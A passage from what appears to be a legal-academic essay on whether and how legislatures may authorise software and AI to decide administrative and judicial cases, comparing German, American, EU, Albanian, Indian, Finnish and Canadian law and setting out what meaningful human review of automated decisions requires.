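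Whether this is a break depends on what counts as the decision. The court looks for a sufficient overall level of legitimation and allows strength on one route to make up for some weakness on the other. A defender of automation can therefore argue that the official decided all the claims in advance when she approved the program's rules, but this holds only if she could read the rules and predict their results. A trained model is weak on both routes because no appointed person settled its answers in advance, and those answers reflect past decisions, including mistakes, as well as the statute.

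The court also defines official decisions broadly, including internal ones that only set the conditions for later work. Choosing a model, its training data and the score at which it refuses a claim fits this definition. If a contractor's engineers make those choices and nobody at the agency understands the choices well enough to approve them, people with no official appointment have exercised public power. Control over individual cases, such as having an official sign every refusal, does not fix this.

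### What parliament must settle itself

Under the court's essential-matters rule, parliament may not leave questions essential to people's basic rights to the executive. In 1978 the court applied the rule to a planned fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar, a technology whose consequences nobody could fully foresee. It held that the choice for or against nuclear energy belonged to parliament, which had made it in the Atomic Energy Act, and that the authorities could work out the changing technical standards.

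A similar split would suit automated decisions. Parliament would settle whether software may decide, in which kinds of case, and what the affected person can do about a decision, leaving the technical details to the agency.

A 2023 ruling is more relevant, although it concerned police searches rather than adjudication. Hesse and Hamburg had allowed their police to run software that combines data from many separate files. The court found both laws unconstitutional because they put too few limits on the data and the methods. It held that lawmakers could leave some of the rules to the administration but had to set the basic limits themselves. By the same reasoning, a law that merely permits automation would be insufficient wherever the software can seriously affect someone's rights.

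German lawyers have long complained that the rule is circular, because a matter is essential whenever the court says it is. A ministry planning to automate benefit refusals therefore cannot be sure in advance how much parliament must specify in legislation.

### The American tests

American law requires much less. Under a test from 1928, Congress may give an agency power if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency's use of that power. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for failing this test only in 1935, and it has accepted phrases as loose as "the public interest". In 2025 it again declined to make the test stricter.

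In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), the American legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that machine learning can pass the legal test for delegation. To train a model, someone has to state its objective, a quantity to maximise or minimise, in exact mathematical terms. This makes the objective more precise than most of the principles that the courts have accepted. Coglianese and Lehr add that the law distrusts delegation to private parties because those parties have interests of their own, which an algorithm lacks.

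Their conclusion is probably right, but the precision of the objective does little to support it, because the principle has to come from Congress. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that an agency cannot make an overly vague statute constitutional by adopting a narrower reading of its own, and an objective written by the agency's engineers cannot do so either. Machine learning passes the test mainly because the test is so easy that the statute would pass whether officials or an algorithm applied it.

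The major questions doctrine is stricter, requiring an agency that claims a power of great economic or political significance to show that Congress clearly granted it. No court has decided whether this covers a switch from human to machine adjudication. An agency could argue that it is regulating nothing new and has only changed how it does its work. But replacing the judges who hear disability appeals nationwide would be hard to describe as a routine change.

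Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, interprets the Supreme Court's recent cases as an effort to shift power to bodies that outsiders can understand and hold responsible. One of them, *Jarkesy* (2024), moved certain civil-penalty cases from agencies' own tribunals to courts and juries. For those cases, even a clear statute would not let an agency delegate the decision to a machine. Meanwhile, the executive has pushed federal agencies to adopt AI faster through a White House memorandum, under which they have reported 3,611 uses, 445 of them "high-impact". Most of these uses are not adjudication.

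Caputo's earlier paper, *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025), draws broader lessons from this body of law. It concerns decisions about governing AI, such as the level of risk at which a developer must test a model thoroughly, rather than court rulings. The law offers a useful comparison because legislatures have long had to supervise agencies that know more than they do. Caputo concludes that delegation should have a specific and limited purpose, that some matters should stay with humans, and that the public should be able to comment. He also thinks procedure can partly make up for a supervisor's lack of expertise. For example, a court that cannot tell whether a pollution limit is correct can still check that the agency considered the evidence and gave its reasons.

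Most of this carries over to adjudication, but the duty to give reasons is the hardest part to transfer. American courts require an agency to give its true reasons, not a plausible justification made up later. If one model scores a claimant and a language model then writes the explanation, that explanation is the kind of later justification the courts reject. Caputo hopes that techniques for examining a model's internal workings will eventually reveal more than anyone can learn about an official's motives. Until they do, a legislature that authorises a trained model should not assume that the model's written explanation satisfies the duty.

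### General and specific permissions

Sweden authorises automated decisions in a single sentence of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018. Under that sentence, one official may decide a matter, several may decide it together, or an agency may decide it automatically. It does not limit the type of case or the technology, so in practice each agency chooses what to automate.

This has some advantages. No agency has to wait for its own amendment, and the Act's ordinary duties, such as giving reasons, apply to automated decisions too. But parliament has never debated most of the uses it has allowed. It passed the sentence when automated government systems followed written rules, although the word "automatically" also covers trained models.

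The sentence did not settle the matter for local government either, where the gap in the chain of appointments had become an ordinary problem of statutory wording. Swedish municipal law let committees delegate decisions to people, but it had to be amended in 2022 before municipalities could automate them generally.

Other countries authorise automation one field at a time, as Estonia does in its sectoral statutes. German law requires a separate legal basis for each fully automated field and excludes decisions that involve discretion. Finland combines a general statute with a formal deployment decision for each procedure. Australia's social security legislation lets the head of the responsible department use computer programs to make decisions and treats the results as that official's own. This legal fiction helps identify whom to sue, but it does not mean that the official has seen the decision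 or could explain it.

A specific statute makes lawmakers consider the use they are authorising, but it can set as few limits as a general one. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make almost any decision a benefits officer could make, across dozens of benefits. Permission to use a computer also does not make its calculations lawful. Australia's Robodebt scheme had no legal basis for the way it calculated people's debts.

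The Swedish approach is reasonable for systems that apply written rules under a statute that leaves no discretion, since parliament has already made the decision. A trained model adds choices that parliament has not made, so it needs its own statute naming the task and the goal.

### Policy made in the code

Programmers can change the rules of even a carefully drafted statute when they turn it into code. Danielle Keats Citron, an American law professor, describes an example from Colorado in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Between 2004 and 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's system for deciding claims for medical aid, food stamps and other benefits, and the system went on to make hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. One rule denied medical aid to women with breast cancer based on income limits that were not in the law.

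Some of these were plain mistakes, but others arose because a program needs more specific rules than a statute provides. A statute may say that a claimant must have "good cause" for missing an appointment, but a program needs a list of causes, so somebody has to decide whether to include a broken-down bus. Officials used to settle such questions claim by claim, and a claimant could argue with them. Once a programmer settles the question, the answer applies to everyone. Citron objects that this answer is a new rule, made without the public notice and comment that American agencies must normally provide when they make rules. She argues that agencies should not automate policies that have never been through that process.

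A trained model raises the same problem, with less to inspect. Its designers have to choose what it should predict. The data doesn't show who was entitled to sickness benefit, so they might use past approvals instead, which treats the old office's habits as if they were the law. This choice isn't written in the code as a policy, although it affects more people than Colorado's rules about income.

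The policy can also change after approval. When a supplier updates the model, claimants with the same facts may get different answers under an unchanged statute. Caputo's 2026 article proposes that the agency should have to go through a new public process if an update amounts to amending the rule the system applies. The idea is sound, but it depends on the agency testing the old and new versions on the same cases, since otherwise nobody will know that the rule has changed.

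### Choosing the trade-off

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), the New York bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues, is still the clearest example of a policy choice hidden inside a model. Its data are old, but the structure of the choice has not changed.

The algorithm ranked defendants by their predicted risk of failing to appear in court. Someone then had to choose a cutoff, and everyone above it would be jailed until trial. The study's main results, up to 24.7% less "crime" or up to 41.9% less jailing, come from two different cutoffs. "Crime" here means failure to appear, because New York law at the time required judges to consider only that risk.

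The table applies the percentages to 1,000 defendants, using round starting figures close to those in the study.

| | Jailed before trial | Released | Failed to appear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judges' decisions | 260 | 740 | 110 |
| Algorithm, same number jailed | 260 | 740 | 83 |
| Algorithm, same number failing to appear | 151 | 849 | 110 |

Both algorithmic options are better than what the judges did, and the ranking is the same in both. One jails 109 more people than the other to prevent 27 missed court dates, or about four people for each date. The data cannot show whether that is worth it. The upper figures also assume that the people the judges jailed would have behaved like released people with similar records, so the real number jailed for each missed date prevented may be different.

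Judges had been making this trade-off case by case, whereas an algorithm applies a single rate to the whole city. That is a good reason not to leave the choice to whoever configures the software. An American court would probably find an intelligible principle in an instruction to secure attendance at trial, and either line would satisfy that instruction. Under the German rule, parliament would almost certainly have to make a choice that decides whether 109 people go to jail.

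The legislature should at least define the harm to be predicted and set a range for the risk threshold. An agency could then choose the exact threshold after a public consultation. A software team should not make this choice for legislators, even if they may be reluctant to endorse a number of people in jail. Legislatures can make such choices, as New York's did in 2019 when it ended cash bail for most misdemeanours and non-violent felonies.

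### Public authorship of a model's principles

*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) would involve the public more directly. Abiri starts from a method developed by the AI company Anthropic, which writes principles in ordinary language and trains a model by rewarding answers that fit them. He thinks a private company has no standing to write these principles for everybody. He proposes that the public draft them through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations, and that every leading model operating in the jurisdiction be trained on them, whether a government or a company runs it.

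Abiri calls this a thought experiment and admits that it assumes, without proof, that AI will transform power relationships and that the training method does what its developers claim. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran a small trial of the drafting part. They asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles, then trained a model on the result. The trial showed that the public can supply usable text, but the participants were a sample and had no authority to bind anyone else.

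For legal decisions, the larger difficulty is that principles are too general. "Do not jail people unnecessarily" would be a sensible line in a public constitution, but it is consistent with both versions of the bail algorithm. A court's model should also follow the existing constitution and statutes, and lawyers would soon dispute which text prevails. A defendant also could not learn from the principles why the model had decided against her. Abiri accepts that Anthropic's version does little to make individual decisions less opaque, and a better-authorised text would not by itself change how the model reaches them.

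The proposal has one advantage over legislation, which is that a consultation can include people who cannot vote, such as immigration applicants, who are the most exposed to some of these systems. That makes public drafting most useful for decisions below the level of a statute, such as setting the cutoff for a risk score. An agency could publish the options with the expected number of errors for each and be required to respond to comments. The legislature would still have to give the result legal force.

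### Albania's virtual minister

In Albania, the executive acted first. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI system, as a minister who would rid public procurement of corruption. Choosing the winner of a tender means applying the law to particular bidders, so it is a form of agency adjudication. Diella's avatar gave a speech in parliament on September 18, during the session on the new government. *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) reports that the speech included the argument that the constitution does not mention "flesh or blood".

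The legal basis was much weaker than the announcement implied. CP24 (2025) reported that President Bajram Begaj did not call the role a ministerial post, and the German broadcaster DW found that Diella was not among the 16 members of the cabinet he approved. His decrees instead made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". No statute defined the system's tasks or limits.

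Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike out those parts of the decrees. The court rejected the request on October 8, 2026 and published its reasons on November 9. 24-ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën* (2026) reports that the court held it could not review the decrees in the abstract because they addressed one person, the prime minister, and set no general rules. The court also held that the members lacked standing to bring a dispute over constitutional powers, and it did not rule on the merits.

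The government won the case, but the court's reasoning gives it very little authority to delegate. The court found the decrees an insufficient legal basis for new powers or state structures. It described Diella as a data-processing tool without legal personality, and said that technology cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) adds that the court called for a clear and predictable legal framework, especially where results affect people's rights, and for a way to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data. Responsibility stays with the official to whom the law gave the power. The German court's two routes lead to much the same conclusion.

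*Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the court's view that, because Diella is not a person, the rules on eligibility, incompatible offices and the verification of an election do not apply to it. A government could therefore get the publicity of having a minister without the checks that apply to one. Judges Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi dissented. They thought the court should have examined the merits, since a minister has to be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility, and they did not accept that the title was only a matter of image.

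The people behind the software still need oversight. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the agency that developed Diella is under investigation over alleged bid-rigging. Anila Bisha, the actress whose image Diella uses, is also suing. She says she agreed to lend her image to an assistant on the government's services website, not to a minister. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) reports that a court refused to suspend Diella immediately but let Bisha's case proceed.

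Diella still operates, and the press still calls it a minister. Most of its visible work is on that website, where it helps people find services and obtain documents. 24-ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports a video message that gives its use as about 20,000 interactions a day and its new task as contributing to procurement reform. That description does not include a power to award contracts. If an authority let Diella choose a winner, a losing bidder could cite the Constitutional Court's reasoning against the award.

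## Setting the limits of delegation

A statute that authorises software to decide cases must also define which cases. Lawmakers and agencies have used five tests: whether the law leaves room for discretion, how much harm the decision can do, which institution makes it, whether it favours the person affected, and whether the parties agreed to it. Each test works well for the decisions its authors had in mind but gives strange results for some others.

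### Discretion

The best-known limit is section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, a provision added in 2017. According to the text in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an agency may fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits this and the agency has neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. Discretion is a choice about what to do once the legal conditions are met, such as whether to close a dirty restaurant or only warn its owner. A margin of judgment is freedom in deciding whether the conditions are met. German courts accept one in a few matters, such as marking exams, where they do not replace the examiner's assessment with their own. If an agency has neither, there is one correct answer under the law, and a court can check it in full.

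Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) report in *Germany*, a survey of the country's law on automated decisions, that commentators think parliament wanted to limit full automation to matters that computers handle easily. There are only a few practical examples of full automation so far, such as broadcasting-fee notices and vehicle registration.

The test handles vague legal terms badly. Suppose a statute requires an agency to grant a permit unless a "prevailing public interest" prevents it. Formally the agency has no discretion, but someone still has to weigh the interests. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer note that some scholars would exclude such decisions from automation, though nothing in the provision's legislative history supports them. German officials also have no discretion over refugee status, because the law obliges them to recognise anyone with a well-founded fear of persecution. Read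 literally, the test would let a statute authorise a machine to decide whether a woman's account of her imprisonment is believable.

Parking fines raise the opposite problem, because German authorities have discretion over whether to pursue a minor offence. Section 35a does not govern fines, which have their own procedural code, but its test would require a human to decide the parking fine while allowing a machine to decide the asylum claim.

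Agencies can also avoid section 35a by keeping an official in the process, because German law does little to restrict software that only recommends an outcome. The EU's Court of Justice addressed a similar gap in a case about Schufa, a German credit-scoring company, when it held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank relies on it heavily when refusing a loan. The ruling makes it harder to avoid the law by adding a token human. But a commentator cited by Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer points out that it replaces the clear question of whether a human took part with the question of how much the human's part mattered, which is hard to prove.

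Breaking the rule also has limited consequences. A decision that an agency automated without a legal basis is unlawful but usually not void. Scholars treat section 35a as a procedural provision, so a court may be able to disregard the breach. But the decision may be void if the software exercised discretion.

Bavaria dropped the discretion test in 2022. Its digital law requires authorities to check their decision-making algorithms regularly for appropriateness, objectivity and cost-effectiveness, and to offer advice and hearings in non-digital form. The law governs at the system level instead of setting a fixed limit, so how well it protects people depends on how well authorities carry out the checks.

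### Stakes

Canada limits delegation by the harm a decision could do. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to fill in a questionnaire about each automated system and the people it affects. The resulting score places the system at one of four impact levels, from Level I, where the effects are brief and reversible, to Level IV, where they are irreversible and perpetual. A department may leave decisions at Levels I and II to the system. At Levels III and IV, which cover scores above 50% of the maximum, a human must make the final decision.

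This test does not depend on whether a statute calls an official's decision discretionary, so an asylum claim would score high either way. Its weakness is that it assigns one level to the whole system rather than to each person affected. A delayed payment of 200 dollars is a nuisance to most claimants, but one of them may lose her home over it.

A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for its safeguards may also deduct 15% from the impact score. A system with a raw score of 55% then falls below 50%, from Level III to Level II, and no longer needs a human to make the final decision. Good safeguards make errors less likely, which is a reason to give credit for them. But they don't reduce the loss to a claimant whom the system wrongly refuses, and the deduction removes the requirement for a person who might have noticed the error.

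### The institution that decides

Germany's Basic Law entrusts judicial power to judges, but it is difficult to decide what counts as judicial power. In 1967 the Federal Constitutional Court held that tax offices could not impose criminal penalties, because punishing crime is a judge's task. Parliament then turned minor traffic offences into regulatory offences, which agencies may punish with fines, and in 1969 the court accepted this. An agency could now fine a driver for the same speeding that had previously been a crime, and a judge became involved only if the driver objected.

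The limit therefore moves when lawmakers reclassify a matter. It also gives no protection at the first stage of an asylum claim, because a federal agency decides the claim and judges hear only appeals. Even in the courts, it does not cover payment orders. The German code of civil procedure lets courts process these by machine, much as Estonia does, on the view that nobody is judging whether the debt exists.

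The EU's AI Act also classifies some AI used in courts as "high-risk". Annex III covers systems used by or for a judicial authority to help research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. It also covers tools that do the same work in alternative dispute resolution if the outcome has legal effects. High-risk systems are permitted but subject to duties. For example, the provider must manage risks, control data quality and make human oversight possible. Recital 61 states that the final decision must remain human, but a recital explains a law and cannot create a duty by itself. Someone trying to stop a court from using an AI judge would have a stronger case under a national constitution or the EU's data protection rules.

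Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems if they pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they do not materially influence the outcome. Exempt uses include tasks that only prepare for an assessment. Systems that profile people are never exempt. The provider decides whether the exemption applies and must document its reasons.

In a long case, preparatory work is hard to separate from the decision. A tool that sorts a file by date does little harm, but one that summarises 3,000 pages for a judge may settle the case if it omits the one letter in which the debtor disputed the debt. A court should not accept a provider's claim that such a tool falls under the exemption for preparatory tasks without testing what its summaries leave out.

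The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on May 19, partly clarify the boundary. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement does not affect a system's classification under the draft because it does not change the system's purpose. A drafting tool therefore cannot escape the high-risk class just because a judge signs the result. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that the draft leaves lawyers' own tools outside the justice category because lawyers do not act on behalf of a judicial authority. The same legal research tool could therefore be high-risk in a judge's office but fall outside the justice category in a lawyer's office. This difference is reasonable because only the judge's mistakes are binding.

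None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for courts. The regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Until the duties apply, courts that want equivalent safeguards for the tools they buy have to write them into their own contracts and rules.

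### India's draft rules for courts

India's proposed limits on AI in courts depend on the task. The Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026), dated June 3, distinguish adjudicatory functions, which apply law to facts to determine someone's rights, from administrative ones such as scheduling. With written approval, courts could use AI for scheduling, transcription, translation, legal research and similar work. No system could adjudicate or sentence "without mandatory Human-in-the-Loop", and a judge would have to independently evaluate any output on those questions.

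The draft bans risk scores for every purpose, including bail. An Indian court could not use the kind of algorithm that Kleinberg and colleagues tested on New York's bail records, however well it predicted. The draft also bans any use of opaque systems that may materially affect a party's rights or liberty, and no authority may relax these prohibitions.

Elsewhere the draft strongly favours adopting AI. Courts must look for useful AI tools, and anyone who refuses or restricts one must record reasons. An officer can skip checking an AI output if she writes down why. Under this exception, a judge would still have to evaluate a proposed sentence, but it seems she could rely on an unchecked summary of the evidence. Mondaq's *Critical Analysis Of India's Draft Regulations For Use Of Artificial Intelligence* objects that the draft declares human primacy without dealing adequately with automation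 bias.

The line between adjudication and administration is also less clear than the draft's definitions suggest. The draft counts scheduling and "docket prioritisation" as administrative, but a program that lists a bail application for next month instead of tomorrow can keep someone in jail longer.

The rules do not bind anyone yet. The Supreme Court of India extended the period for comments to July 15. The Indian Express' *Inside SC’s proposed regulations for AI use in courts* explains that each High Court's chief justice would decide when the rules take effect in the courts below. The Hindi newspaper Jagran still called them draft rules in a report that appears to date from late November 2026.

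### Which way the decision goes

Finnish Customs automates acceptances and leaves most refusals to people. In 2022 it issued about 3.76 million decisions, of which software made about 3.6 million, or 96%. The software follows rules that people wrote in advance, does not learn, and never imposes sanctions. If it cannot accept a declaration, an official hears the customer and decides. Since January 2024 the same division has applied when a customer requests a review and presents a new claim or new evidence. Software can grant the request in full, but only an official can refuse it or grant something different.

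Software may normally decide only in the customer's favour, on the reasoning that a person who gets what she asked for needs no protection from an automated decision. There are two exceptions: software may reject a request to invalidate an import declaration before clearance, and it may close a matter when the customer has missed a deadline. Customers in the second group cannot ask for a review, but they can submit a new declaration.

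The test fails when a decision that favours one person harms another. Every order that a creditor wins is an order against a debtor, so a court cannot automate only the favourable decisions. Finnish Customs avoids the problem by not automating decisions that concern other parties.

A favourable decision can also be wrong. An importer who picks the wrong product code and declares too much duty has her declaration accepted and overpays. If she declares too little, the public loses money and she has no reason to complain. Complaints are therefore a poor guide to the quality of automated approvals, and an agency that relies on this test has to look for errors itself.

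### Consent

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR) introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued on documents alone. Both parties must opt in. The system analyses the claims and evidence and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews before issuing it. This comes close to a machine decision that a human approves.

An arbitrator's authority comes from the parties' consent, given by contract, so unlike a state judge's authority, it doesn't have to be traced through a chain of appointments to the voters. The state still enforces the award, and American courts set awards aside only on narrow grounds, such as corruption or an arbitrator exceeding her powers. An ordinary mistake of law is normally not enough. Parties who accept an AI arbitrator therefore give up most of their chance to have a court correct its errors.

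A builder and a developer with lawyers can sensibly choose to have a machine decide their dispute. A phone customer who accepts 40 pages of standard terms has hardly made that choice, and if courts treated clicking "accept" as consent, companies could move their customers' claims to a machine. Consent is even weaker when the other party is the state. The EU's data protection regulation allows a fully automated decision with a person's explicit consent, but its recitals warn against relying on consent where the parties are clearly unequal, particularly if one is a public authority. An asylum seeker who could have a machine's decision this week or a human's in two years is under heavy pressure to accept the machine's.

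### Where the tests disagree

The table applies each test to four decisions. It uses German law for discretion and institution, the levels in Canada's directive for stakes, Finnish Customs' practice for direction, and freely given agreement for consent. The stakes entries are estimates because Canada's directive does not cover courts.

| | Discretion | Stakes | Institution | Direction | Consent |
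| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parking fine | Human, since officials may let a driver off | Machine | Machine, since an agency imposes it | Human | Machine if the driver freely agrees |
| Small debt | Machine | Machine in most cases | Machine until the debtor objects | Human, since the debtor loses | Machine if both sides agree |
| Asylum claim | Machine | Human | Machine for the first decision | Machine to grant, human to refuse | Human, since the applicant is under pressure |
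| Criminal sentence | Human | Human | Human | Human | Human |

The five tests give the same result only for the criminal sentence. If a legislature allowed automation only for decisions that pass all five, it would have to give up automated parking fines, even though few people would mind a machine deciding them. If passing one test were enough, a machine could refuse asylum.

A workable law has to rank the tests. Stakes should come first, because a wrong refusal of asylum or a wrong prison term can do harm that no later correction repairs. Among lower-stakes decisions, the discretion test should also exclude those that depend on vague terms, as the German scholars propose. The direction test is a good default for agencies that deal with one person at a time, although a legislature could make an exception for small fines if people can easily reach a human. Consent can give people an extra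 option, but it should not permit delegation that the other tests rule out.

Under this ranking, software would decide undisputed small debts and most parking fines. It could also approve a simple permit, but only an official could refuse one. A human would decide every asylum claim, even one the software would have granted, so some refugees may wait months longer. Lawmakers who find that delay unacceptable could automate only the grants, as long as they accepted that some would be mistaken.

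### Deciding what is routine

All these limits sort decisions by type, but an unusual case can turn up within any type. A parking camera records a number plate, a place and a time, but not that the driver stopped because her passenger had a heart attack. Recognising an exceptional case may take the same judgment that the limits are meant to reserve for humans, and there would be little need to limit a program that could always do it.

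Germany's tax code allows automatic assessment as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer describe three ways a tax return can leave the automatic process. Risk-management software may flag it, staff may pick it for a random check, or the taxpayer may ask for a human in a special section of the form. General administrative law also requires authorities to consider relevant facts from a person that the automatic procedure would miss, but it does not specify how she should ask for this.

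Each route misses different people. The risk software can flag only the kinds of unusual case that its designers thought of, and its criteria are confidential, so outsiders cannot check what it overlooks. Confidentiality makes sense when an agency is looking for tax fraud but is harder to justify when it is looking for hardship. The taxpayer can make her request only if she knows that her case is unusual and that the form has a place to say so.

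Random checks of the returns that software does not flag correct few errors, but they show an agency how many cases its software misses. Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 returns need a human, and that the software flags 5,000 returns, including 1,200 of those 2,000. The other 95,000 then contain 800 that it missed. If officials check 1% of the 95,000 at random, they look at 950 returns and should find about eight of the 800. The other 792 people still get the wrong treatment, but eight in 950 implies about 800 in 95,000, so the agency learns that its software misses about two in five of the people who need a human. The estimate is rough because it rests on so few cases, and it assumes that officials recognise an unusual case when they see one.

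Finnish Customs also uses risk criteria and random checks, but for some matters an official first assesses whatever needs individual judgment and then releases the case for the software to finish. This deals with the problem directly, since a human decides whether anything in the case is exceptional. But it saves less labour, because someone has to look at every such case. An agency could reserve this approach for matters where experience shows that the filter misses many exceptional cases.

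### Pressure towards fixed rules

Even a well-drawn limit on delegation may shift over time. In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), the American legal scholars Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman distinguish codified justice, which favours standard rules, from equitable justice, which relies on discretionary moral judgment in each case. They expect AI adjudication to encourage codified justice and to benefit from it. AI offers efficiency and at least an appearance of impartiality, which makes uniform results more attractive and discretion seem arbitrary. As the law moves towards fixed rules, more of it becomes suitable for AI.

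They expect the largest effect in criminal justice and appeals, where many people regard discretion as essential. They also doubt that dividing the work between humans and machines is an easy answer, because the division creates new difficulties. All five tests divide the work this way, and the discretion test is the most vulnerable because an agency can pass it by having less discretion.

Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer describe a borderline case in German law in which an agency that limits its own discretion through internal guidelines may then be able to automate the decision. Suppose officials may waive a late fee "where fairness requires" and the agency adopts a guideline that waives it only for a first delay of under ten days. Software can easily apply that rule. But someone who missed the deadline by a month because he was in hospital can no longer argue for a waiver, even though parliament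 has not changed the statute.

Since 2018, the Danish government has officially aimed to write new laws so that agencies can administer them digitally, with simple rules and objective criteria where possible. This shows lawmakers adapting the law to automation, but it does not prove that AI changes what people value, since the policy was aimed at ordinary administrative savings.

Fixed rules also have advantages, because they treat similar people alike and let a claimant find out in advance where she stands. The shift toward them can also be reversed. The United States introduced binding federal sentencing guidelines in 1987, and the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Language models might reduce the pressure to adopt fixed rules, because they can work with a phrase like "good cause" without a list of causes, although how reliably they do so is a separate question.

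The harm comes mainly when an agency narrows the law to make it easier to automate and nobody with authority has approved the change. A legislature could therefore require the same authorisation for a guideline that removes discretion as for the automation it makes possible. It could also keep a hardship clause that only an official may apply, so that the father with the late fee can still ask a person for an exception.

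## Human review of individual decisions

When only an official may apply a hardship clause, it won't help a father charged a late fee unless the official actually reads his case. Laws on automated decisions increasingly reflect this by requiring more than a person's presence, but they are much less clear about what that person has to do.

### What the law asks of a reviewer

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", so it does not apply if a human takes a real part in the decision. If nobody does, the decision is allowed only where it is necessary for a contract, the person affected has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it.

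Agencies mostly rely on authorisation by law, the basis for automated decisions that carries the weakest right to human intervention. If a decision is based on contract or consent, Article 22 of the GDPR lets the person obtain human intervention, state her view and contest the decision. If it is authorised by law, the article requires only "suitable measures" to protect her, and human intervention is mentioned in recital 71, which is not binding. A benefits claimant may therefore have a weaker right to human intervention than a bank customer.

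In 2018 guidance, the EU's data protection authorities warned that organizations cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

In its Schufa ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to credit scores on which a lender "draws strongly". Schufa had argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. If the court had accepted this, the applicant would have had nobody to ask for an explanation. The bank did not know how Schufa had calculated the score, and Schufa could have refused to explain it on the grounds that it had not made the decision.

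The ruling also matters to any agency that gets risk scores from another organisation. The court did not set a numerical threshold for "strongly". The most obvious measure, how often an official agrees with the score, is misleading because an official who checked every case perfectly would still agree with a highly accurate tool nearly every time.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaces Article 22 in UK law, similarly treats a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act does not otherwise define "meaningful", though it lets a minister specify by regulation what counts. It also relaxes the rule on solely automated decisions by generally allowing organisations to make them unless the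 decisions rely on sensitive data, such as health records. The organisation must inform the person and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

Under both laws, these safeguards apply only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. An agency that assigns a competent official to every case therefore does not have to provide them. If that official makes a mistake, the claimant has no right under these provisions to a review by another person, although she may be able to appeal under other laws.

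Once the duties in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act apply, the provider of a high-risk system will have to design it so that people can oversee it in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the court or agency to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

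Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) objects that Article 14 presumes human overseers have almost superhuman capacities, although research has shown that people easily slip into rubber-stamping. The criticism is especially fair for the duty about automation bias, since a person can know about a bias and still have it.

Courts can also require human involvement in decisions. Lexxion (2026) describes the Israeli Supreme Court's judgment in *Ben Cohen v Municipality of Ramat Gan* as the country's first to impose a human-in-the-loop requirement.

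In a 2021 paper, Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some insisted that officials keep their discretion, and others asked for meaningful human input. He found that people are mostly unable to do the job these policies give them. He also thought the policies made faulty algorithms look acceptable, because a human was supposed to be watching.

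### The difference between review and a signature

A reviewer needs enough time to reach her own view. An official who has to approve 100 benefit refusals in a seven-hour day has about four minutes for each, which is enough to check the name and the sum but not to read a medical report. Neither Article 22 of the GDPR nor Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets a minimum review time. Review time is easy to measure, but an agency is likely to cut it first, because agencies usually buy the software to save time.

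The reviewer also needs information about the case that doesn't come from the software. If she sees only a score and a summary from the same program, she can check whether they agree but not whether either is right. An official who has met the claimant may know something that is not in the file.

A reviewer who writes down a provisional view before seeing the software's proposed answer can compare the two, whereas one who sees the answer first may let it shape how she reads the whole file. Taiwan's drafting tool followed the safer order for the verdict, which the judge entered before the model wrote anything. However, forming an independent view takes nearly as long as deciding the case without software.

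A competent reviewer knows the tool's typical mistakes as well as the law. A benefits officer will probably recognise an outdated income limit in a rule-based program. But a precedent invented by a language model looks just like a real one, so the reviewer has to know to look it up.

Finally, the reviewer needs real authority to depart from the output, which a "reject" button does not guarantee. If she must justify every departure in writing but can agree with one click, agreeing is easier. She has even more reason to agree if her managers count departures as errors, or if she expects to be blamed for any that go wrong.

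An agency can test its reviewers by planting fictitious files among their cases, some with known errors and some without, and counting how many of each they change. Those two counts largely determine whether review makes decisions more accurate. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether security staff notice them.
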